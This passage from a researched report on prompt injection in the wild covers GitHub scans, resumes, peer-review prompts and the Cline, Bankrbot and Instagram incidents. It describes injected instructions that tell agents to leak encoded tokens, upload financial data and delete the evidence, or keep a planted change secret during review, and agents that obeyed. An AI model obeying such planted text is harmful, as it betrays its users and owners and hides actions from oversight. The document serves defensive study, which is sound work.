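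Adding up the companies' cases could count some pages twice. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that another company, Forcepoint, found a page whose metadata directed agents to a donation link on the payment service Stripe. This may be the same page as one Unit 42 had described. Forcepoint also found identical wording on several sites, which suggests shared tools, but neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

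### Bug reports on GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Many projects there use AI agents to sort bug reports and review proposed changes. These agents read text from strangers, and some can run commands or access passwords and tokens.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, scanned 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments posted between August 2025 and September 2026 for text that GitHub does not display to people but that an agent receives. Language models picked out passages that seemed to address an AI, and a program removed text that came from projects' own templates. People then reviewed the remaining 5,251 items, which left 2,281 findings.

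| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A project coordinates its own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Someone steers what an AI writes, such as the language of a review | 374 | 16% |
| A project restricts, identifies or traps other people's agents | 345 | 15% |
| Attack | 43 | 2% |

Nakibly and Babo count text as an attack if it is meant to make another party's agent act against that party. In July 2026, for example, somebody filed an ordinary-looking bug report for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. A hidden comment in the report instructed the project's own agent to run a command that would copy its access token to a place where later steps might leak it. The command also encoded the token, which would stop GitHub from recognising and masking it in the logs.

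Nineteen of the attacks tried to steal secrets like this. Another 16 tried to use the agent for an unrelated task, and 8 tried to forge its decisions, for instance by stating that a report had already passed review. One account made 11 of the 43 attacks, all on the same day and all to get agents to promote its projects. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that a command ran, so researchers may have been behind some of them.

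Nakibly and Babo then gave the 43 attacks to five models acting as the kinds of agent the attackers had targeted. The models could request commands, but their commands were not run. Four models never followed a hidden instruction, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, fully or partly followed the instructions in 8 of the 43 attacks (19%).

The 142.7 million items contained 43 attacks, or about one per 3.3 million items. Luna carried out 8 of the 43, so an agent running Luna that read every item would carry out an attack about once per 17.8 million items. The estimate for the other four models is zero, but 43 attacks are too few to prove immunity. By the rule of three (3 divided by the number of trials), each could still be vulnerable to as many as 7% of such attacks.

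These figures come from a test, so they don't show how often attackers succeeded on GitHub. The researchers wrote their own short instructions for the agents and recorded a single response to each attack. A real project may use a weaker model or better safeguards. Removing hidden comments before the model read the text stopped every attack, but doing so on GitHub would also delete notes that projects write for their own agents.

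Findings per million new bug reports and proposed changes more than doubled between June and September 2026. Nearly all of this growth came from projects coordinating their own agents. There were 15 attacks in June, 11 of them from one account, followed by 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September.

### Why keyword searches mislead

Nakibly and Babo also searched one month of GitHub posts for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by projects' owners, 123 matches remained, of which 7 were planted instructions and 116 were false. In 53 of the false matches, the phrase was ordinary English, such as "new instructions". Another 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of software that detects attacks. The rest included games, checklists and notices against AI.

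The same search would miss an attack written in everyday language, with nothing resembling "ignore previous instructions". One hidden passage contained instructions for a coding agent to add a command to a chat program and make it award a certain user a million points whenever somebody used it. The agent was also supposed to keep the award secret during review, on the grounds that it was a surprise.

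Language models are better than keywords at this task, but people still need to check their work. The stronger model labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but only 32 of them were among the 43 attacks that the reviewers confirmed. It had labelled the other 11 confirmed attacks as attempts to steer an AI's writing.

False alarms are hard to avoid when real attacks are this rare. Suppose a detector finds every attack and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 harmless items. If 3.3 million items include one attack, the detector will find it and raise about 33 false alarms, so about 97% of its warnings will be wrong.

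### Job applications

Hidden text is far more common in resumes. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scanned 196,682 resumes from the recruitment software company hireEZ. Their detector looked for text that was tiny or matched the background, then used a language model to judge whether that text was an attempt at manipulation. It flagged 2,030 resumes, about 1%.

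More than 90% of the flagged resumes contained no instruction. Most of these applicants hid lists of skills, descriptions of experience or requirements copied from a job advertisement. Instructions such as "Hire Me" appeared in 9.5% of the 993 flagged resumes in one dataset and 4.3% of the 1,037 in the other. Together these are about 139 resumes, or 0.07% of all resumes in the two datasets.

Applicants were hiding keywords before employers commonly used language models to screen resumes. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the detector flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of resumes in every half-year through 2023. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. Most of the 1% therefore reflects an older practice that would probably exist without language models.

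Keywords hidden in a resume contain no instruction, so they shouldn't count as indirect prompt injection. But if a machine-learning system ranks the resumes, the keywords can count as evasion, like the innocent words that spammers add to emails in a good word attack.

The 1% figure is therefore the relevant one for an employer deciding whether to check for hidden text of any kind, while the 0.07% figure is relevant for one worried about instructions. The distinction also affects which tool to buy. On a test set of 10,000 resumes, two general detectors of prompt injection caught only 5% and 7% of the manipulated ones, because they were built to recognise instructions. A third caught 87% but flagged so many unmanipulated resumes that fewer than 1 in 100 of its warnings were correct.

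Zhang and colleagues describe their 1% as a conservative lower bound, but the evidence for this is weak. They estimate that 86% of the detector's warnings are correct, so false alarms inflate the figure. They also checked 100 resumes that both of their detection methods had passed and found no hidden text. But with a sample that small, as many as 3% of the passed resumes could still contain hidden text, which would be several times the number that the detector found.

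The study supports level 3 because it has no data on who got an interview. None of the instructions looked like the output of an optimisation program, so the strict count of computed attacks is again zero.

### Papers and their reviewers

Some scientists who review papers for journals and conferences now ask a language model to write the review. *Nikkei Asia* reported in July 2025 that authors had begun to hide instructions for these models in their papers. *Publish to Perish* (2025) notes that people had already mentioned the idea on social media.

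Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 papers containing hidden instructions for language models on arXiv, a website where researchers share their work, often before publication. Ten included instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three included instructions on which strengths to praise and suggested trivial weaknesses to mention.

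Lin found the papers by using a search engine to look for known wording, and calls the result a lower bound rather than a rate. Researchers could also hide an instruction in the version they submit and delete it before making the paper public. Reviewers' AI systems may therefore receive many more than 18 papers with hidden instructions, or hardly any.

Some people defended the instructions as traps for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this because someone setting a trap would tell the model to do something noticeable that doesn't help the author, such as review a different paper. It is less clear whether the instructions worked. In Lin's test they had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked the model for criticism, but Lin cites other research in which planted text raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99.

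ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, drew the same distinction. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it compared hidden requests for a good review to attempted bribery but allowed hidden text that detects AI reviewers. In 2026 its organisers hid such text in every submitted paper and identified hundreds of reviewers who had used AI against the rules, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers who had agreed to those rules broke them.

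This is good evidence that hidden instructions can affect the models people use in their work, although the people who planted them were enforcing a rule. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a model that ignored the instruction, or how many noticed the result and deleted it. A scan that only checked for hidden instructions would also flag every one of those submissions, even if their authors had done nothing wrong.

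### Comparing the rates

The scans are easier to compare after recalculating each rate from a count and a total that belong together.

| Collection | Total | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1.2 billion | 9,676 with any instruction (8 per million) | 127 with one from a user (0.1 per million) |
| GitHub posts | 142.7 million | 2,281 with hidden text for an AI (16 per million) | 43 attacks (0.3 per million) |
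| Resumes | 196,682 | 2,030 with hidden text (about 10,300 per million) | About 139 with instructions (about 700 per million) |

Nakibly and Babo compare their 16 per million with roughly 13 per million on the web, a figure that divides all 15,387 instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' web study by 1.2 billion pages. But Khodayari and colleagues found 3,312 of those instructions through targeted searches of two other services, outside the 1.2 billion pages. Without them, the web rate is about 10 instructions per million pages, with 8 pages per million containing at least one.

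Correcting this makes GitHub's rate appear twice as high as the web's, but two-thirds of the GitHub findings are projects' messages to their own agents. Without them, GitHub's rate is about 5 per million, lower than the web's. The narrow counts aren't equivalent either, because a user's comment on a web page may be a joke and the resume figure includes some false alarms.

### Rare attacks and chosen targets

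Attackers on GitHub did not choose items at random, so an average per item is not a good guide to risk. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were on projects belonging to six large technology organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine named tools or output fields of the agent they targeted, which suggests that the attacker had read the project's configuration first.

Four of the attacks were on Gemini CLI, more than on any other project. GitHub numbers each project's bug reports and proposed changes in a single sequence, and the latest of the four was number 28,901. Even over the project's whole history, that is about one attack per 7,200 items, roughly 460 times the GitHub average.

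An agent that reads 100 new items a day would meet an attack about once in 91 years at GitHub's average rate, and once every 72 days at Gemini CLI's rate. If the agent followed 19% of the attacks, as Luna did in the test, an attack would succeed about once a year at Gemini CLI's rate.

The damage from a successful attack also varies. A hijacked agent that can only add labels might put a bug report in the wrong queue, while one with a token that lets it change the code could let an attacker alter software that thousands of people install. Maintainers of a popular project can therefore judge their risk much better from the number of attacks on similar projects and their own agent's permissions than from the figure of one in 3.3 million.

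## Attacks that took over deployed AI agents

Outsiders have sometimes got a deployed agent to harm its users or owner, although hidden instructions are rare on the open web and few of them are attacks. At least three cases were public by December 2026. In one, someone released unauthorised software under the name of Cline, an AI coding tool. In another, a trading bot gave away cryptocurrency worth at least $150,000. In the third, Meta's support assistant helped hackers take over about 20,000 Instagram accounts. Only the Cline case closely resembles the indirect prompt injection that researchers had demonstrated.

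### The Cline compromise

On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers added an AI agent to their GitHub project to sort bug reports. Whenever anyone with a GitHub account filed a report, a program copied the report's title into a prompt for Claude, which could run commands on a temporary machine.

The security researcher Adnan Khan realised that a stranger could put instructions for Claude in the title. In *Clinejection* (2026), he reports that Claude followed them in every test he ran on a copy of the project. The agent could not change Cline's code, but it shared a cache (stored files that speed up later jobs) with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. An attacker who could run commands through Claude could replace files in the cache and wait for the nightly job to load them. That job held publishing tokens, a kind of password, that also worked for Cline's ordinary releases.

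Khan reported the problem privately to Cline on January 1, 2026, and followed up three times without getting an answer. He published his findings on February 9. Cline's developers removed the agent within 30 minutes and began to replace the tokens. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), they deleted the wrong token for npm, a service that distributes software packages, and left the exposed one active. The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working tokens. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all.

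On February 17, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that they hadn't asked for. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. Its extensions for code editors were unaffected.

Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports the security company StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. This is about what ordinary traffic would produce in eight hours, since another company put the tool's downloads at around 90,000 a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours. Automated systems make many npm downloads, so the number of people affected was probably lower.

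Cline found no sign that the release gave anyone access to users' data. The incident was still a mild case of documented harm (level 5) because people got software they had not agreed to install. The release could also have carried a program that steals passwords.

### How the token was stolen

Public accounts disagree about whether prompt injection is confirmed as the cause. In its post-mortem, Cline explains what an attacker could have done with prompt injection and says that a third party used the token, but doesn't explain how that party got it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) says the actor "reportedly" exploited prompt injection. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method of theft. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), however, reports as fact that someone exploited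 the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it.

Khan had found signs of tampering before he published. Between January 31 and February 3, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way typical of a cache-tampering tool he had released. He thought the bug-report agent was the most obvious way in, but he couldn't be sure.

The strongest evidence comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury recovered a deleted bug report from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened the report on January 28, 12 days before Khan's disclosure. The report's title contained an instruction copied from Khan's public test project. If Claude had followed the instruction, it would have run the attacker's code. The account closed the report about five minutes after opening it and changed the title to "user error".

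If this report led to the theft, Snyk's account has the order wrong, because the attacker stole the token before the disclosure and used it afterwards. The public evidence includes the attempt and the later signs of tampering, but no log of Claude running the command, and the attacker deleted the script that the command would have fetched. Prompt injection is still very likely the cause, because Claude followed the instructions in all of Khan's tests and nobody has produced evidence of another route.

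Bargury concluded that the attacker's account probably belonged to someone who hunts for flaws to earn rewards. A day before this attack, the same account had used an ordinary software flaw to attack a test project that the software company New Relic had invited people to search for weaknesses. But neither Cline nor the people who downloaded the release had agreed to a test, so it makes sense to count this as a real attack.

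This attack also belongs in the strict count if prompt injection was the cause. Spammers and advertisers mostly used cruder tricks than those in research papers, but this attacker copied a researcher's text, which required no mathematics and no copy of the model.

### Instagram accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet

In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could help people recover their accounts, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Hackers discovered they could ask it to add their own email address to someone else's Instagram account. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which the assistant then sends a code to the new address, and the attacker uses the code to reset the password.

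Meta reported that the takeovers affected 20,225 people, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The takeovers began around April 17, between two and seven weeks after the assistant's launch, and Meta discovered them on May 31. The hackers posted pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House's old account. They also claimed to have taken short account names that could be resold for more than half a million dollars, though this figure comes only from them.

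In a notice quoted by this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, Meta said that the assistant "functioned as intended" and that separate code failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. If so, a web form connected to the same code would have had the same flaw. Under a broad definition, this was still an attack on an AI system, because the attackers chose their requests to make the system err. They typed those requests openly into their own chats, so it was not indirect prompt injection.

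The cryptocurrency case involved two AI systems on the social network X. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, and Bankrbot carries out cryptocurrency trades that people request in public posts. Bankrbot's makers had automatically created a wallet for Grok's account. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that nobody at xAI administered this wallet and that posts from Grok's account controlled it.

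AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) dates the theft to May 4, 2026. A user reportedly sent the wallet a digital membership card, which unlocked transfers, then asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code. Grok posted the translation, which was an instruction to Bankrbot, and Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB tokens, a cryptocurrency, to a wallet named in the message.

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. Bankrbot's makers say about 80% of the money came back, which would leave $30,000 to $40,000 in dispute. Someone deleted the original message, so CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* relies on other people's descriptions of the method.

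Grok translated a message at a user's request, and Bankrbot then made the costly error of treating the translation as an order from the wallet's owner. Bankrbot had already acted on Grok's posts in March 2025, when it issued 17 new tokens, one of which reached a market value of $30 million. Bankrbot's developers then blocked Grok from using their service, according to OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025). The block was evidently no longer working 14 months later.

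| Date in 2026 | Agent | Loss | How well the cause is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to February | Cline's bug-report agent | Unwanted software in about 4,000 downloads | Prompt injection is very likely, but no public log confirms it |
| April to May | Meta's support assistant | 20,225 people affected | Meta confirmed that a check was missing |
| May | Bankrbot, through Grok | $150,000 to $200,000, about 80% of it returned | Several accounts agree, but the original message is gone |

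There may well be other cases. People notice when an account is defaced or a wallet is emptied, but they might not notice if an assistant sent a few files to a stranger.

### Demonstrations and other crimes involving AI

Many reports of hijacked agents describe researchers' demonstrations. The best known is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email could make Copilot leak company files while it summarised the mailbox, even if the user never opened the email. Hive Security gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10, but that score measures potential damage. EchoLeak remains at level 2 because no attacker is known to have used it.

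*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team, Manifold Security, attacked Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can read a user's email and calendar. The extension starts some built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check whether a click was real, so another extension could forge one and make Claude read the user's Gmail. This would happen silently if the user had turned on "Act without asking". Claude was carrying out a task that its own extension had passed to it, so the attack did not need any text to fool the model.

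In October, researchers at Zenity Labs showed that hijacking one agent on Amazon's platform for business agents could give an attacker access to every other agent in the same account and region. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) reports that they got a public agent to reveal its temporary credentials, which worked on the other agents under the platform's default settings. The researchers could then read private conversations and alter the other agents' memories.

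Other researchers looked at llms.txt files, which websites publish to guide AI systems, and found unclaimed references on 120 domains, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. A criminal who claimed one might get agents to install malware.

Some real crimes are also easy to mistake for hijackings. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) describes thieves who ran their attacks with Claude and two other model families. Those agents were working for the thieves. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes criminals who took over models their owners had left exposed, then used them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. An exposed model is an access problem, like the missing login in Ray.

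Of the 12 cases in the headlines, three were hijackings. The other nine were these demonstrations and crimes.

### Time from demonstration to harm

How quickly attackers followed researchers depends on which demonstration you count from. Researchers showed in early 2023 that hidden text on a web page could take over Microsoft's Bing chatbot, about three years before the unauthorised Cline release. EchoLeak came eight months before the release. But Khan's first visible tests on his copy of Cline's project were on January 2, 2026. The attacker used the same trick on the real project 26 days later, and the release followed 20 days after that.

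The gap was probably three years because companies took that long to connect language models to valuable tools. Bing's chatbot could mislead the person using it, but it had no publishing tokens to steal. Maintainers of an agent that already has access to such tools should plan for the shorter interval.

The interval from disclosure to exploitation is harder to state, because the attack on Cline began before the public disclosure.

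| Starting point | Days until the malicious bug report | Days until the unauthorised release |
|---|---|---|
| Cline adds the agent, December 21 | 38 | 58 |
| Khan warns Cline, January 1 | 27 | 47 |
| Khan publishes his findings, February 9 | −12 | 8 |

Khan's decision to publish therefore can't have caused the initial attack, although his public test project probably helped the attacker. Publication also got the agent removed within half an hour, after 39 days of private warnings had achieved nothing. It is unknown whether publication prompted the attacker to use the token. The attacker couldn't have made the release on February 17 if Cline had deleted the right token on February 9.

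No one is known to have publicly demonstrated the attack before the Instagram takeovers. Hackers apparently found the flaw themselves within weeks of the assistant's launch, and instructions spread on the messaging app Telegram only at the end of May. A company that waits for researchers to publish an attack could miss such a flaw.

### Tools for sale

Criminals have begun to sell software that writes indirect prompt injections. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described tools advertised on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions.

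The calendar tool exploits calendars that add invitations automatically, as some do. An assistant may read the invitation while summarising the user's day, even if the user has never opened it. In one example, the hidden text tells the assistant to upload financial data and then delete the instruction. If this worked, the deletion would remove the evidence that an investigator needs.

It is far from clear that the tools work. One puts its instruction in a part of a PDF file that an assistant may never read. Antivirus products found nothing wrong with that file, but it contained no malicious code for them to detect. Sellers can also make money from subscriptions even if their customers steal nothing.

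Proofpoint sells email security and so benefits from concern about such attacks, but it called the tools experimental and said it had not seen criminals use the email technique regularly or on a large scale. It suspected that criminals had little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still worked so well. The advertisements are evidence of intent and preparation and support level 3 at most.

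### Failures of models and failures of permissions

In all three harmful cases, the system gave the agent, or the code behind it, powers that strangers should not have been able to use through a request.

| Case | What the AI did | What the rest of the system allowed | Ordinary measures that could have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Very likely followed an instruction in a bug report | A stranger's text could lead to commands and then to publishing tokens | Read-only tools, a separate cache, or deleting the right token |
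| Bankrbot | Treated a translation as an order | A public post could authorise a large transfer | A transfer limit or approval by a person |
| Instagram | Passed on a request for a new email address | The system sent a reset link without checking the address | Checking the address, or a second login step |

The Cline case is the clearest example of a model failing, and a more resistant model would have made the attack harder. But anyone could open bug reports for free, and the attacker opened several more between January 28 and 31. If Claude had followed only 1 in 100 malicious instructions, and each attempt were independent, 50 attempts would have given the attacker about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If Claude had been unable to run commands, the attacker would not have reached the cache even if Claude had followed the instructions in all 50 attempts.

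Cline's developers reached much the same conclusion. They compared the agent's permissions to letting every GitHub user run commands on the machine. They removed the agent, stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced long-lived npm tokens with credentials tied to a particular release job. Khan had recommended limiting the agent to reading files and running a few necessary commands, which would have let it keep sorting bug reports.

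The second login step is the best-tested measure in the table. The hackers who posted the Instagram video admitted that their method failed on accounts with it, even though the assistant was the same. The step protected only the users who had it, but Meta could have protected everyone by checking the address.

Ordinary security is less likely to be enough for an assistant such as Copilot. It is mainly used to combine a company's private files with messages that may come from strangers, so removing its access to either would make it much less useful. The company can still block ways for data to leave, such as by stopping the assistant from contacting unfamiliar websites, but this works less well if its job includes emailing people outside the company. The user could approve each email, but someone who approves 100 a day may stop reading them carefully. The model's resistance to planted instructions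 therefore matters more for such an assistant than it did for an agent that only had to sort bug reports.

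## Why some demonstrated weaknesses are exploited and others are not

Attackers have caused documented harm by fooling identity checks, jailbreaking chatbots and hijacking AI agents, but there is still no confirmed case of anyone using a researcher's sticker or projected image against a car on a public road.

| Domain | Highest level of evidence | Best available rate | What attackers used |
|---|---|---|---|
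| Spam, phishing and malware filters | 4 | About 2.2% of the pages that confused one phishing detector | Simple tricks against the same weakness |
| Content moderation | 4 | About 1 in 930 pictures on two Chinese platforms | Simple edits against the same weakness |
| Identity checks | 5 | None (one group succeeded in 30 of 44 applications) | Mostly simple fakes, but also blended faces, which researchers study too |
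| Driving systems | 2, or 4 if traffic cones count | No public case in 270 million robotaxi miles | Nothing that researchers had published |
| Jailbreaks | 5 | None | False pretexts, rewording and split tasks |
| Hidden instructions in documents | 3 | 43 attacks in 142.7 million GitHub posts | The published method, usually in a cruder form |
| Hijacked agents | 5 | None (three public cases) | Very likely a researcher's own text in one case |

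None of these domains has a confirmed gradient-based attack. An explanation therefore has to cover why attackers target some systems and not others, and why they rarely compute their attacks.

### Success, gain and cost

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers weigh costs against benefits. In a simple version of this idea, a method succeeds with probability p, success is worth G to the attacker, and an attempt costs C, including labour and the risk of punishment. The expected profit is p × G − C. The attacker picks the method with the highest expected profit, or does nothing if every method is expected to lose money.

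Suppose a phishing page earns $500 if it gets past a detector. Blurring the logo costs $20 and works 30% of the time, so the expected profit is 0.3 × $500 − $20 = $130. A computed change works 60% of the time but costs $2,000 in expert labour, so the expected loss is $1,700. If automation cuts that cost to $20, the computed change has an expected profit of $280. It is more profitable than blurring whenever it costs less than $170.

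This assumes that the computed change still works 60% of the time on the real detector. If it worked only 7% of the time, it would earn $15, and blurring would be the better choice even if computing were free. Such a drop is plausible, since only 2 of 30 combinations worked when researchers tried three published road-sign attacks on commercial cars.

The calculation also treats every page as a separate purchase, although a phisher could build a tool once and reuse it. If $1,980 of the $2,000 pays for the tool and each page then costs $20, the computed attack overtakes blurring at the 14th page. Many phishers make far more pages than that, so it is puzzling that they haven't switched to the computed attack.

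In a 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, suggested that the expensive part of an attack is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable mark, rather than computing the change to a phishing page. Without that variety, a defender who catches one page can block the rest, and the phisher has to pay for a new tool. Berlin also asked why a company should prioritise these attacks when so many attacks of more common kinds already get past its detectors.

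Attacks on language models are much easier to reuse, because anyone can copy the text, as Cline's attacker did. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the hidden instructions in their web study. Attackers use published methods when those are the easiest that work, so ease of reuse probably explains why such methods turn up in attacks on agents but not in attacks on image classifiers.

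### When success is worth little

Most people would gain nothing by making a stranger's car miss a stop sign, and they could go to prison if somebody died. The few who want to do it have easier methods than an adversarial sticker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams et al., 2018) points out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down works on every car in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

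Lack of motive can't fully explain the driving case, since some people do want to interfere with robotaxis. They have used traffic cones and eggs, as the model predicts for people with a motive and a cheap method. By contrast, criminals have repeatedly attacked identity checks. A fraudster who passes one can get a loan or a bank account for laundering money.

An attack can be very dangerous and still be rare, because the attacker may gain little from the harm it causes. Apruzzese and colleagues warn against treating the victim's loss as equal to the attacker's gain. In an extreme case, an attack could cause a fatal crash and earn the attacker nothing.

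The gain from an attack can also change while the weakness stays the same. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) describes false news aimed at AI agents that trade shares. In its backtest, a simulation on past market data, each false story predicting a price rise made an agent place orders worth $16,000 to $17,000, most of its $20,000 buying power. Writing and posting the story cost almost nothing, but the estimated profit from trading ahead of the agent was only about $10.

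Few criminals would carry out this attack for $10. If 10,000 similar agents read the same story, the estimated gain would rise to $100,000 for the same work. That figure is rough, because so many orders would move the price. Still, the attack could become worthwhile just because more people use such agents.

### What outsiders can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 practitioners about what outsiders could do with their AI systems. Only 4.1% gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, and an attacker needs both to compute an attack on the model directly. Another 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs but not access the model, and 48.1% allowed no outside queries.

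Even where attackers can query a system, the query limits often don't match those in research. Attacks in eight of the papers that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Between 24% and 29% of practitioners' systems were open to such attacks. Only 4.8% of practitioners reported a limit in that range, but the attacks also work on systems with higher limits or none.

Research on poisoning also tends to assume more access than practitioners report. Of 16 poisoning papers in the comparison, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30% of the training data. About 72% of practitioners said that outsiders had no access to their training data, although some of these practitioners had collected part of it from public sources that an attacker might reach.

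These are practitioners' own reports, with a margin of error of about six percentage points, and practitioners can't report routes they don't know about. Access was unrelated to how much the respondents knew about security, so the restrictions may exist mostly for business reasons. If so, a company could remove them to attract customers without noticing that it had lost a protection.

Access to the system doesn't explain which domains attackers choose. Outsiders can't inspect Gmail's spam filter, but spammers still evade it. Anyone with enough money can buy a car and practise on it, but there are no known sticker attacks on the roads. Limited access better explains the absence of gradient-based attacks, but only partly, because a determined attacker can sometimes get the model. People have extracted Apple's NeuralHash from the iPhone and reverse-engineered Cylance's antivirus product.

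### What the rest of the system does

Other layers of defence reduce the value of a better attack on the model. Suppose a spam post has to pass an image classifier and three other checks, each of which independently lets half of the spam through. A crude edit that gets past the classifier 50% of the time gets 0.5 × 0.5³, or about 6%, of posts through all four. A computed edit that gets past it 90% of the time gets about 11% through. If a successful post is worth $500, the computed edit adds $25 to the expected value of each attempt, and the spammer would probably gain more by working on the other checks.

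*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on deployed systems with millions of users. The researchers had full access to the systems, but they seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every component and the model's parameters. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the code that combined the outputs of several models. In video, a pattern computed to fool the model often worked in some frames and failed in others.

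A defender can notice an attacker's failed attempts. If the system stops answering after several suspicious inputs, the attacker needs new accounts or more time to continue. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) also found that the probing needed for many published attacks looks very different from ordinary use. Simple checks could stop some attacks before they produced a working input, though not in every application.

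Eykholt and colleagues use a 2023 conference paper to show how many assumptions an attack can depend on. In that paper, a hospital employee wants to open a patient's file without alerting software that detects suspicious access, so the employee also requests other files as cover. To plan these requests, the employee needs the detector's internal details and at least part of the hospital's access log.

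Eykholt and colleagues calculated that someone who knew 30% of one week's log would know about 24,700 requests. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140. That figure may be somewhat low, because a doctor may open each file several times and see what colleagues open, but the gap is still very large. An employee with enough access to close it, such as someone in the IT department, could probably bypass the detector altogether.

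Layered defenses don't keep attackers away entirely, though. Spammers keep attacking Facebook despite its four layers, because some spam still gets through and each attempt is cheap. Layers mostly make it harder to profit from an attack that fools a classifier in the laboratory.

### Attacks that nobody has noticed

The table certainly omits some exploitation. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that attacks on machine-learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise, but gives no rate.

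Unrecorded attacks could also differ from recorded ones. Analysts see the pages that leave a phishing detector unsure, but not those that fool it completely, so the record may overrepresent crude attacks relative to those computed by an algorithm.

Some evidence suggests that this bias has not led us to miss many computed attacks. Researchers found none among pornographic advertisements, using software that caught nearly all of their own test examples, and a computed suffix would be easy to notice in a jailbreak conversation. No comparable check exists for most spam and malware filters, so the number of missed attacks is most uncertain there.

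### Evidence that costs are falling

Several publications from 2026 suggest that attacks are getting cheaper. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that this could expose systems that attackers have so far ignored. Attackers have concentrated on widely used software because finding a flaw and building a working attack costs about the same whether a program has a hundred users or a million. If AI agents do most of this work, small and poorly maintained systems become worth attacking too.

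*Mako* (2026) reports the cost of part of that work. An automated system attacked 104 practice websites for $478.99, or about $4.61 for each one it solved. The sites had ordinary web flaws, so this figure doesn't measure the cost of fooling a model. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents can now improve the methods for computed attacks with little human help. This reduces the need for expertise, but attackers still need access to a suitable model.

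Google expects hidden-instruction attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. It says such attacks used to seem exotic and difficult, and a hijacked system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Systems are now more capable, which makes them more valuable targets, and attackers have begun to automate their work. In the model, this means p and G are rising while C is falling.

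The evidence from GitHub doesn't clearly support this forecast yet. Nakibly and Babo found no clear rise in attacks there between June and September 2026. The chance of success may also be falling. Most of the models they tested followed none of the attacks, so a cheaper attack could still earn less than an older one did.

Cheaper automation also helps with other kinds of crime. If an AI agent can break into a website for $5, a criminal may prefer to steal the customer database instead of attacking the fraud detector. In the phishing example, the computed attack became the better choice because its cost fell to $20 while blurring's success rate stayed at 30%. If automation also tried hundreds of blurs and raised that rate to 65% at the same cost, blurring would be the better choice again. The 2026 results show that researchers can attack more cheaply, but there is no public case of a criminal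 using cheaper automation to compute an attack on a deployed model.

### Criticism of research practice

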